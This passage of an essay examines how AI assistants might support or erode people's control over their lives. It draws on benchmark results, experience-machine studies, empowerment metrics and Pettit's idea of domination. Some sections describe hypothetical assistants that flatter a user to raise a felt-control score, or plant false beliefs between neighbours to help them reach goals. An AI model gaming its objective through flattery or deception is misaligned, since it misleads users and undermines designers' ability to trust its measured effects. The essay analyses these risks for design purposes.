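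Companies could ask for ratings later, when people know how things turned out. This would help with messages that users come to regret, but less with false beliefs, since many users would still hold them. Someone would have to check the assistant's claims against the facts to find those.

### Testing the assistant instead of the user

Researchers can also test how an assistant behaves without relying on users' opinions of it. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested 25 language models on six kinds of behaviour that they expected to support people's agency:

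| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | Asks for missing information | 24% |
| Avoiding value manipulation | Respects an unusual preference, such as a love of palindromes | 42% |
| Correcting misinformation | Points out a false claim in the user's message | 40% |
| Deferring important decisions | Leaves a choice such as quitting a job to the user | 39% |
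| Encouraging learning | Guides a student without giving away the answer | 34% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | Declines to become the user's partner or financial adviser | 33% |

For each behaviour, the researchers used 500 messages written by a language model. Another model scored the replies to these messages, starting at 10 and subtracting points for each fault. For example, a reply lost 7 points if it gave the full solution to a student who had asked only for guidance.

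The models' overall averages ranged from 18.2% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 54.6% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models weren't always better. Three versions of Claude 3.5 scored about 90% on maintaining social boundaries, while the two Claude 4 models scored 13% and 24%. Over the same period, Claude models became much more likely to ask clarifying questions. The newest models tested date from August 2025, so the scores don't describe today's assistants.

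The benchmark tests what assistants write, so it doesn't measure whether people who use a high-scoring assistant have more control. It also depends on debatable judgements about what supports agency. When 468 people scored some of the replies, they often disagreed. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against treating the score as a target, and acknowledge that some users may prefer lower-scoring assistants. If Helen needs a train quickly, she may want the assistant to guess which station she means instead of asking.

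### When people want to defer

Users may also approve of conversations with disempowerment potential because they have good reasons to let the assistant decide. Sharma and colleagues accept this and don't treat deference as harmful in itself. Suppose Helen is exhausted and asks the assistant to turn down her cousin's invitation. If the message says what she meant, she has saved an evening without losing anything she cares about. An assistant that first questioned her about her values would be tiresome and would ignore her decision about how to use it.

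This argument works better for actions than for beliefs. Helen can choose to let the assistant handle a letter, but when she asks whether her neighbour is avoiding her, she wants the truth. If she approves of a comforting answer, that doesn't mean she has agreed to be misled.

People who defer most may also be at greater risk. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment, signs of actual disempowerment were more common when users treated Claude as an authority, were emotionally attached to it, depended on it or were in distress. These are correlations, and people in a crisis might have regretted their actions whatever Claude had said. Still, the correlations are a reason not to assume that someone who defers has weighed the risks.

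An assistant could make deference safer by asking Helen in advance which decisions she wants to hand over. It could then send routine refusals on its own, but show her a draft of any letter that might end a friendship. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that assistants check in with users from time to time. Helen's assistant could show her a few of the messages it had sent and ask whether they matched what she would have wanted to say.

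## Would the feeling of control be worth having without the control?

If Helen felt in charge of her life but wasn't, and never found out, would she have lost anything? The answer depends on what makes a life good for the person living it, which philosophers call well-being. Hedonists think well-being consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain. If they are right, the feeling of control is worth just as much to Helen without the control, as long as it is equally pleasant and has the same effects on how she feels later.

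### Nozick's machine and a smaller one

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. The user floats in a tank with electrodes attached to the brain and believes everything is really happening. Nozick thought we would refuse to spend our lives in it, for three reasons. We want to do things, not just experience doing them. We want to be a certain kind of person, but someone who has floated in a tank for years is not brave, kind or witty. And we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can build.

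Almost everything in the tank is fake, so refusing it doesn't show that people value control in particular. Suppose instead that a device leaves Helen at home among real people and takes away only her influence. It detects what is about to happen and makes her want to bring it about. When her insurer has already decided to send a refund, she feels an urge to ask for one. She writes a good letter, the letter gets lost, and the money arrives. The insurer would have paid anyway (ΔP = 0), but as far as she can tell, her efforts nearly always succeed.

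Nozick's point about doing things still applies. Helen writes the letter, but she doesn't get herself the refund. His point about character is weaker, because she can still be patient, funny or kind to her neighbour. It applies only to the extent that the device, by choosing her aims, also decides when she is persistent. She also keeps her contact with the real world, at least as Nozick described it in 1974. But the device takes away her power to change things, and in 1989 he added that people want to change reality as well as experience it, and want to choose freely, "not merely the appearance of that".

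The refund itself is real, but that wouldn't satisfy Nozick. He also imagined a "result machine", which produces in the world any result its user would have produced. He was most disturbed that all these machines live people's lives for them.

### Would people refuse?

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, Nozick's argument is most convincing as an inference to the best explanation: most people care about reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is that reality is good for them. Hedonists can therefore reply that something else explains why people care about it.

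In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice. He asked students whether they would want to leave if they learned that they had been in a machine all along. The share who would have stayed was 87% when leaving meant waking up in a maximum-security prison, 50% when it meant life as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and 59% when they were told only that real life would be nothing like the life they knew. If people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality, most of these students should have wanted to leave, at least for Monaco. De Brigard suggested that people prefer whatever life they already have, which psychologists call status quo bias. He still defends this explanation in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025).

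De Brigard's groups were small, with about two dozen students at most. Leaving the machine also meant losing every friend and familiar place, and the philosopher Basil Smith argued that wanting to keep those is reasonable rather than biased. Hawkins (2016) makes a more basic objection in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*. De Brigard's students imagined being in a machine that had given them an ordinary life, so their answers show that they didn't think such a life was terrible. Hedonists make a different claim, that a machine offering the most pleasure would give people the best possible life.

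Later studies tried to remove the bias. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2014) asked students to choose for a stranger, Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019) again asked people to choose for themselves, and told some of them that their family and friends had all entered machines of their own.

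| Choice | Participants | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original machine, for oneself | 79 students | 16% |
| For Boris, with the machine more enjoyable | 77 students | 55% |
| For Boris, with both lives equally happy | 81 people online | 10% |
| For oneself, with the machine more enjoyable | 140 Americans online | 42% |
| The same, after family and friends have entered machines | 101 Americans online | 68% |

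The wording matters a great deal. About a third of the students who refused Nozick's original machine gave reasons that the scenario ruled out, such as fear that the machine would malfunction. Between the original version and the first version about Boris, acceptance rose by about 16 percentage points when Weijers removed distracting details, by 12 when the choice was for a stranger, and by another 12 when the stranger had already spent half his life in the machine. The last change targets status quo bias most directly, and it accounts for less than a third of the rise.

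In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr (2018) found that philosophers were little better than other people at judging experience machine cases. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others had misread or embellished the story.

These results weaken Nozick's argument, but they don't show that hedonism is true. Someone can think that reality is good for people and still choose the machine for Boris because he would enjoy life there much more. Rowland thinks many people hold this view, which would explain why almost everyone chose reality when the two lives were equally happy.

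Rowland's result has weaknesses too. Participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good, although only one of the 73 who chose reality said they would have picked that answer. More importantly, Boris didn't have to give up any pleasure to choose reality. When both lives are equally pleasant, even someone who is 99% sure that only pleasure matters has enough reason to choose reality. The result therefore suggests that people give reality some weight, but not how much.

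None of these studies was designed to test control separately, but two of Weijers's surveys come close. In 2011 he told students that people in the machine "still made autonomous decisions", and 75 of 124 (60%) chose the machine for Boris. In the 2012 version (the one in the table), people only felt as if they made decisions, and 55% chose it. The two versions were otherwise the same. If people cared a great deal about real choice, acceptance should have fallen sharply, but the drop was small enough to be due to chance. However, the surveys used different students in different years, some students may have skimmed past the wording that differed, and even the "autonomous" decisions affected only a simulated world.

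### Control that nobody notices

Now suppose Helen spends years writing to her council to ask for a pedestrian crossing. An official passes on her letters, and the council builds the crossing because of them. By then she has moved away, and she dies believing that nobody read a word. She had real control over the outcome and used it, but she never felt it. (The tenant who could stop a wrongful charge but never writes is a different case, because his control has no effect.)

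Besides hedonism, there are two main families of theories of well-being. Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as achievement or friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Hawkins adds that what matters might instead be knowing the truth about one's own life. The theories disagree about Helen's two cases:

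| Theory | She feels control over the refund but has none | She has control over the crossing but never feels it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | As good as real control, if equally pleasant | No benefit, unless the effects reach her experience |
| Desire theory | Bad in one respect, if she wanted her own effort to succeed | Good, because her letters achieved what she wanted |
| Objective list that includes achievement | She has achieved nothing | She has achieved something |
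| Knowledge of one's own life | She is wrong about why the refund came | She is wrong about what her letters did |

The device makes Helen want whatever is about to happen, so most of her desires come true. According to desire theories, she loses out only if she also wants to be the one who brings those things about. Someone who wanted only the refund, or only the feeling, would lose nothing. For the same reason, these theories imply that Nozick's machine is good for the minority who really want to enter it.

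The knowledge view treats the two cases alike. Hawkins points out that if only knowledge matters, a person who knows that a desire was not fulfilled is as well off as one who knows that it was. Few people would say that about the crossing, so knowledge is more plausible as one good among several.

A mixed theory can explain why many people will feel that something is missing in both cases. Hawkins distinguishes the claim that only experience matters from what the philosopher James Griffin called the experience requirement, roughly the idea that nothing can benefit people unless it affects their experience. Someone could accept this requirement and still think real control is better than the illusion of control. On that view, the crossing did Helen no good, and the device does her less good than real control would. Pallies notes that some objective lists include goods that partly consist of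 a person's attitudes, so a list could include control that the person recognises and values.

Surveys suggest that when most people judge how well someone's life is going, they give more weight to the person's feelings than to the facts, but some weight to both. *Happiness and well-being* (Kneer and Haybron, 2024) described a cheerful man who doesn't know that his family and friends despise him. Participants judged how well his life was going mostly by how he felt, although the deception affected whether they called it a "good life" more than whether they called him "happy".

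*The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, a study of 1,128 people by Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, compared ratings of fictional characters who were happy without having what they wanted with ratings of characters who had what they wanted but were unhappy. On average, participants rated how well the characters' lives were going at 5.6 out of 7 for the happy ones and 3.7 for the unhappy ones. This doesn't settle how people would judge Helen, because the characters knew their own situation, and the stories may have made the unhappiness more extreme than the unmet desires. Professional philosophers lean the other way. In a survey that Bronsteen and colleagues cite, 13% accepted hedonism, 53% accepted an objective list, and 77% said they would not enter Nozick's machine.

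### Three ways a feeling of control can be valuable

A feeling of control can be pleasant in itself, lead to effort or better health, and be evidence that a person really has control. Nozick's argument directly concerns only the first.

Even if Nozick's experience machine argument works, it shows that pleasant experience isn't all that makes a life good, not that feeling in control is worthless when the control is missing. Nozick thought the machine's pleasures could be quite acceptable in limited doses. If a passenger on a grounded aircraft can't do anything about the storm, an illusion of control might improve her afternoon without taking away any control she could have had.

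The argument also leaves open what feelings of control cause. Patients with panic disorder were calmer when they had a dial that did nothing, and this effect doesn't depend on whether hedonism is true. Someone who would refuse to spend their life in the machine could still accept the dial for an hour. Nozick also allowed that time in the machine might change a person in ways that help in real life afterwards. Unlike calm, effort is usually useful only if it affects the world, and the letters Helen's device makes her write achieve nothing.

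The device also destroys the feeling's value as evidence. Suppose Helen has control in half of the situations she faces. Without the device, she feels in control in 90% of those situations and in 30% of the others. When she feels in control, the chance that she is right is 75%:

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

If the device makes her feel in control 90% of the time in both kinds of situation, that chance falls to 50%, so she can't use the feeling to judge whether she is in control. This follows from how the device works and doesn't depend on accepting Nozick's argument.

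Even a hedonist could therefore have a good reason to refuse the device. If Helen can't tell which of her efforts work, she may choose badly and end up less happy. Nozick's tank avoids this problem, because the machine supplies good experiences whatever she believes. People who refused a more realistic device might only be worried about making bad decisions.

A fair test would have to rule out that worry. Researchers could describe two versions of Helen's life in which events turn out equally well for her and everyone else, but her own choices make a difference in only one. They could then make the life without control gradually more enjoyable and measure how much extra enjoyment it takes before people choose it for her.

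## How could felt and actual control be weighed in an AI objective?

To train an assistant to give people more control, designers have to measure control numerically. Channel capacity leaves out what people believe and feel, and surveys of feelings are a poor guide to what people can do. Two recent proposals include people's beliefs in the calculation, but neither settles how much the feeling of control should count.

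### Objective, subjective and true empowerment

In *Active Inference*, Philip Wilson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of empowerment:

- **Objective empowerment** is the channel capacity calculated from what an agent's actions really do.
- **Subjective empowerment** is the same quantity calculated from what the agent believes its actions do.
- **True empowerment** is what the agent can in fact do, given its mistaken beliefs and its own goals.

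The tenant who thinks letters are useless could send one, but that option is of no use to him until he changes his mind. A measure of true empowerment would have to account for both facts. Wilson and colleagues don't yet have a way to calculate such a measure, so their worked example uses subjective empowerment.

In the example, a simulated agent stands in a maze with cheese on one side and an electric shock on the other. It can go left, go right, or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. If it goes left or right, it is stuck there.

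| Point in the maze | Outcomes the agent can choose between | Subjective empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 (see the cue, or gamble on a side) | log2 2 = 1 bit |
| Stuck on one side | 1 | log2 1 = 0 bits |
| After seeing the cue | 3 (cheese, shock, or the cue again) | log2 3 = 1.585 bits |

At the start, left and right count as a single action because each has the same 50% chance of leading to the cheese. The agent learns from the cue what each action will do, which raises its empowerment by 0.585 bits even though the cheese and the available paths stay the same. An assistant would help Helen in the same way by truthfully telling her which insurers respond to letters.

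The maze example shows why goals are awkward to include in a measure of control. An agent that likes cheese will always visit the cue and then fetch the cheese, so a measure based on its actual choices gives it zero bits throughout. Wilson and colleagues compare this to a footballer in front of an open goal, who could kick the ball anywhere but will obviously shoot. The example doesn't show what happens when beliefs are wrong, because the agent has correct beliefs about how the maze works.

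### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham avoid this problem by asking what a person would achieve under each of many possible goals. Their method starts with a list of goals and a model of how people behave. For each goal, it estimates the probability that the person would attain it if she wanted to. It then squares the probabilities, adds them up and takes the logarithm:

Power = log2 (sum of each goal's probability squared)

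The full formula also gives less credit for goals that take longer, which the examples here ignore. If Helen can attain any of 16 goals for certain, she has 4 bits of power. If 12 of them succeed only half the time, she has 2.81:

All 16 certain: log2 (16 × 1²) = log2 16 = 4 bits

Only 4 certain: log2 (4 × 1² + 12 × 0.5²) = log2 7 = 2.81 bits

Squaring gives extra weight to reliability. Without it, the 12 unreliable goals would count as much as six certain ones instead of three. Heitzig and Potham argue that someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has more power than someone who can choose between two coin tosses. They chose an exponent of 2 partly for symmetry. If 16 outcomes were equally likely whatever Helen did, her score would be −4 bits, while complete control over them would give her a score of 4 bits.

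Beliefs affect the score through the model of behaviour. The tenant won't write even if he wants the charge stopped, so his chance of success is low, which lowers his score. An assistant could raise the score by showing him that letters work. But his feeling of control counts only through its effect on what he does.

The model also limits how many options are worth offering. Suppose Helen is 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as each other option on a menu.

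| Options on the menu | Chance that she gets the one she wants | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87% | 1.60 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.50 bits |

By this measure, 19 options are best for her. An assistant that maximised channel capacity would keep adding more.

The result depends on which goals designers list. If they listed "a refund by cheque" and "a refund by bank transfer" as two goals, Helen's score would rise even though she probably doesn't care which she gets. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this kind of distortion. They also warn that a system might end up with convenient but inaccurate models of people, which would make it look more helpful than it is.

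### Helen's gains and losses in bits

Suppose researchers could measure, in bits, how many goals Helen can reach with her assistant, how many she can reach without it, and how many she feels she can reach. In this invented example, all three figures were 2 bits, or four goals, before she had the assistant. After a year, she can reach 16 goals (4 bits) with its help but only two (1 bit) alone, and she feels she can reach only two.

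The assistant then starts flattering her every day about how brilliantly she runs her affairs, until she feels that she could reach all 16 goals herself.

| | Before the assistant | After a year | After the flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted control | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Felt control | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Unassisted control | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Equal average** | **2** | **2** | **3** |
| **Minimum** | **2** | **1** | **1** |

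Helen gained during the year if we count only assisted control, stayed the same if we use the average, and lost if we use the minimum. The flattery then raises the average to 3 bits, although she can't do anything she couldn't do the day before.

The average also depends on the unit. If we average the number of goals instead of the bits, Helen's average rises from 4 to 6.7 during the year, a clear gain. Neither unit is obviously right for comparing a feeling with a skill.

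### Counting actual control only

Designers could leave felt control out of the objective. The assistant would then have no reason to flatter Helen just to make her feel in control, and her having accurate beliefs would still count to the extent that they helped her act.

But "actual control" could mean control with the assistant or without it, and measures of assisted control miss changes in people's skills, as *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) also points out. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume it might stop working, which would give it a reason not to make people too dependent. This reason is weak if failures are rare. If the assistant were unavailable 5% of the time, Helen would average 3.85 bits (0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 1), still far more than the 2 bits she started with.

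This rule could also reward deception. Heitzig and Potham say their system might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped those people reach their goals. For example, it might tell each of two neighbours that the other had already agreed to pay for a fence. Heitzig and Potham propose a penalty for such false beliefs.

The strongest objection is that Helen's feelings would count only if they changed what she did. She could feel powerless every day, and her score would stay the same as long as she kept giving good instructions.

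### Adding felt control to the score

If feeling powerless makes Helen's life worse, an objective that includes felt control captures a harm that the other figures don't measure. Designers can't infer that feeling from those figures. Wang and Pushkarna note that a person's sense of agency can't be calculated from how they and the AI divided the work, so researchers have to ask the person.

But once the answer is part of the objective, the assistant can improve its score by changing the answer. Telling Helen that she is capable is much easier than making her capable. Some people already value chatbots for this kind of encouragement. A musician in the study by Beacock and colleagues said her AI reminded her of "all the good things that I possess", and she thought it made her feel so capable because it reassured her.

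Reassurance may help the musician improve if it gets her to practise, but then her actual control rises too, and designers can reward that directly. A separate reward for felt control makes the most difference when the feeling changes nothing else, which is also when the incentive to flatter is strongest. Someone can value the feeling of control, and even choose to spend an afternoon in Nozick's experience machine, without wanting an assistant to be rewarded for misleading them.

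Giving felt control a smaller weight would reduce the reward for flattery but not remove it. It would be safer for designers to measure felt control without training on it, and to investigate any sudden drop.

### Taking the minimum

Scoring Helen by her lowest figure stops the assistant from making up for a loss of skill with more refunds or praise. In the example, the assistant can improve her score only by helping her regain some ability to manage alone. This rule is attractive if all three kinds of control are essential.

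However, the rule counts only the lowest figure. Someone with a severe disability may be unable to reach any of the listed goals alone. An assistant could let him run his own household for the first time, yet his minimum would not change. The rule would also rate Helen's old life, with 2 bits on each measure, above one in which she had 10 bits with the assistant and 1.9 on the other two measures. Few people would turn down a gain that large to avoid losing 0.1 bits on each of the other measures.

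Taking the minimum doesn't always prevent flattery either. If Helen had 4 bits of assisted control, 2 of unassisted control and 1 of felt control, flattery could double her score by raising her felt control to 2 bits.

### Setting floors

Another rule is to maximise assisted control while keeping unassisted skill above a floor and beliefs reasonably accurate. Suppose the floor for Helen is 2 bits of unassisted control. The assistant would have to leave her some of the letters, even if this reduced her assisted control from 4 bits to 3.5. Once she was above the floor, it could help as much as she liked. Flattery would break the rule because Helen would believe she could reach 16 goals alone when she could reach only two. Designers would have to ask her what she could do alone, because 16 is correct for what she can do with help.

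The best argument for this rule is that help and learning can go together. In *Proximal State Nudging*, Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested software that helps people drive while guiding them into situations they can learn from. It estimates how well the driver would do from each situation with and without help. If help makes little difference, the situation is probably too easy or too hard to teach much. A driver who takes a bend well but can't recover after drifting wide would get more practice at recovering.

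Sixty people used a driving simulator to practise racing or parallel parking. With the new method, their unaided skill improved up to seven times as much as with ordinary shared control, which simply mixes the person's actions with an expert's. People using it also had half as many collisions as people who practised without help. The software adds learning and performance together instead of setting a floor, but the results suggest that help can protect a skill and still be useful.

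Some organisations already set rules of this kind. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) mentions settings where people work without AI, and requirements to handle a minimum number of cases unaided before getting access to it. Shell makes early-career employees define a problem themselves before they use AI. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes giving junior staff tasks at the edge of their ability, partly so that people who delegate can still judge the results.

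An employer has some reason to pay for this, because it needs people who can step in when the AI fails. In the economic model that Singh and colleagues analyse, doing so may also attract workers who want to build their skills. The company behind Helen's assistant has less reason to pay, since she is less likely to cancel her subscription if she can't manage without the assistant.

The main objection to floors is paternalism. Somebody has to decide which skills Helen must keep, and she may be happy never to write to an insurer again. Sharma and colleagues don't think someone who has GPS loses any empowerment by no longer being able to navigate by the stars. Making that person keep up the skill would waste their time.

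Floors are also hard to measure and sometimes impossible to meet. Testing what Helen can do alone means taking the assistant away for a while, and she may not try very hard if she knows it will be back tomorrow. If an illness is gradually weakening her memory, her unassisted control may fall below the floor whatever the assistant does. Heitzig and Potham warn that using their own measure as a constraint could also leave a system with no acceptable action. Even for healthy people, a floor should probably not be set too high. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that feedback on how people used AI made them rely on it less for answers, but says that getting them to do better alone than people without AI is a further challenge.

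### Letting the person decide

Helen could choose the balance herself. She knows better than a designer whether she would rather have free Sundays or the satisfaction of doing her own accounts, and she will live with the result. Sharma and colleagues warn that even a well-meaning AI risks disempowering people if it substitutes its own values for theirs. Letting each person choose also means designers don't need to find one set of weights that suits everyone.

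People's choices do not always reflect what they would want if they knew the consequences. Claude's users gave above-average ratings to conversations with the potential to disempower them. Singh and colleagues cite research in which learners asked for too much help even when they understood how it would hurt them later. The assistant may also have shaped the preferences it is following. For example, once Helen believes she could easily manage alone, she has no reason to ask for practice.

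So following instructions may not be enough. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that training assistants to do what users ask is in tension with training them to support users' agency.

Letting Helen set her own floors would meet part of the objection to both rules. The assistant could show her what she can still do alone, and she could then decide which skills are worth keeping. She could change her mind later, and nobody would make her practise a skill she was happy to lose. But accurate beliefs should not be optional in the same way, because she needs them to make the other choices.

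### Control at someone else's discretion

All five rules count the 4 bits Helen has with the assistant as hers, but she has them only while the assistant does what she asks. In *Domination and Subordination*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2026) argues that people are unfree in a choice if someone else has the power to interfere in it at will, even if that person never does. He calls this domination. In his example, employees can express political views only because their employer, who could fire them for it, chooses not to.

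In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit also imagines a person facing a row of open doors with a doorkeeper who could shut any of them. The person can choose any door, but the doorkeeper is ultimately in charge. Liking the arrangement doesn't change this, just as prisoners don't become free by learning to enjoy prison. People may not know that someone has such power over them, so felt control can't reveal it.

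In Helen's case, the doorkeeper is mainly the company behind the assistant. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) similarly argues that if an AI system's refusal of a request is coercive, whoever set the system's rules is chiefly responsible, not the system. For Pettit, interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, or misrepresenting it. The company could remove an option by closing the service, penalise one by charging a fee for disputing bills, or misrepresent one by favouring an insurer that secretly pays it.

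The goal-based measure treats this only as a risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the company will refuse when Helen needs the assistant. She can still reach two goals alone, and the other 14 now have a probability of 0.9:

log2 (2 × 1² + 14 × 0.9²) = log2 13.34 = 3.74 bits

A 10% chance of a power cut would give the same result. Pettit would distinguish a power cut from a refusal by the company, because nobody decides whether a storm cuts off the electricity. If the chance of the company refusing fell to zero, Helen's score would return to 4 bits, but she would still depend on the company's goodwill.

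That matters even if the company behaves well. Helen may put up with a price rise, or avoid complaining, because she depends too much on the service to risk losing it. Pettit suggests that people have enough protection if they can look others in the eye without good reason to fear them, or defer to them, because of their power to interfere. Helen could fail this test even if the company never interfered with her.

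Such control still deserves some credit, because nearly everything people do depends on others. Helen needed her bank's cooperation before she had an assistant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that domination comes in degrees. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies the idea to AI, adds that power counts as domination only if someone can use it at will and with impunity. Helen's bank can't keep her money, because the law would make it pay her back.

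Helen's 4 bits therefore accurately measure what she can get done today, but they overstate how much of that control is secure. Pettit explains that domination varies in several ways, such as how long the power lasts and how easily it can be used, so applying a single discount to the 4 bits would be arbitrary. Designers could instead report a second figure for what Helen could still do if the company refused to help. That figure is now 1 bit, the same as her unassisted control.

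Helen could raise this second figure without learning to write letters. Freedom in Pettit's sense requires being independent of another's will, but not being self-sufficient. If Helen could move her records to a competing assistant in an afternoon, she might keep nearly all 4 bits. A legal right to several months' notice would also help, as would a neighbour who could take over the urgent letters. A minimum for this figure would also suit the man with a severe disability better than a minimum for unassisted skill, since he could meet it with other reliable help.
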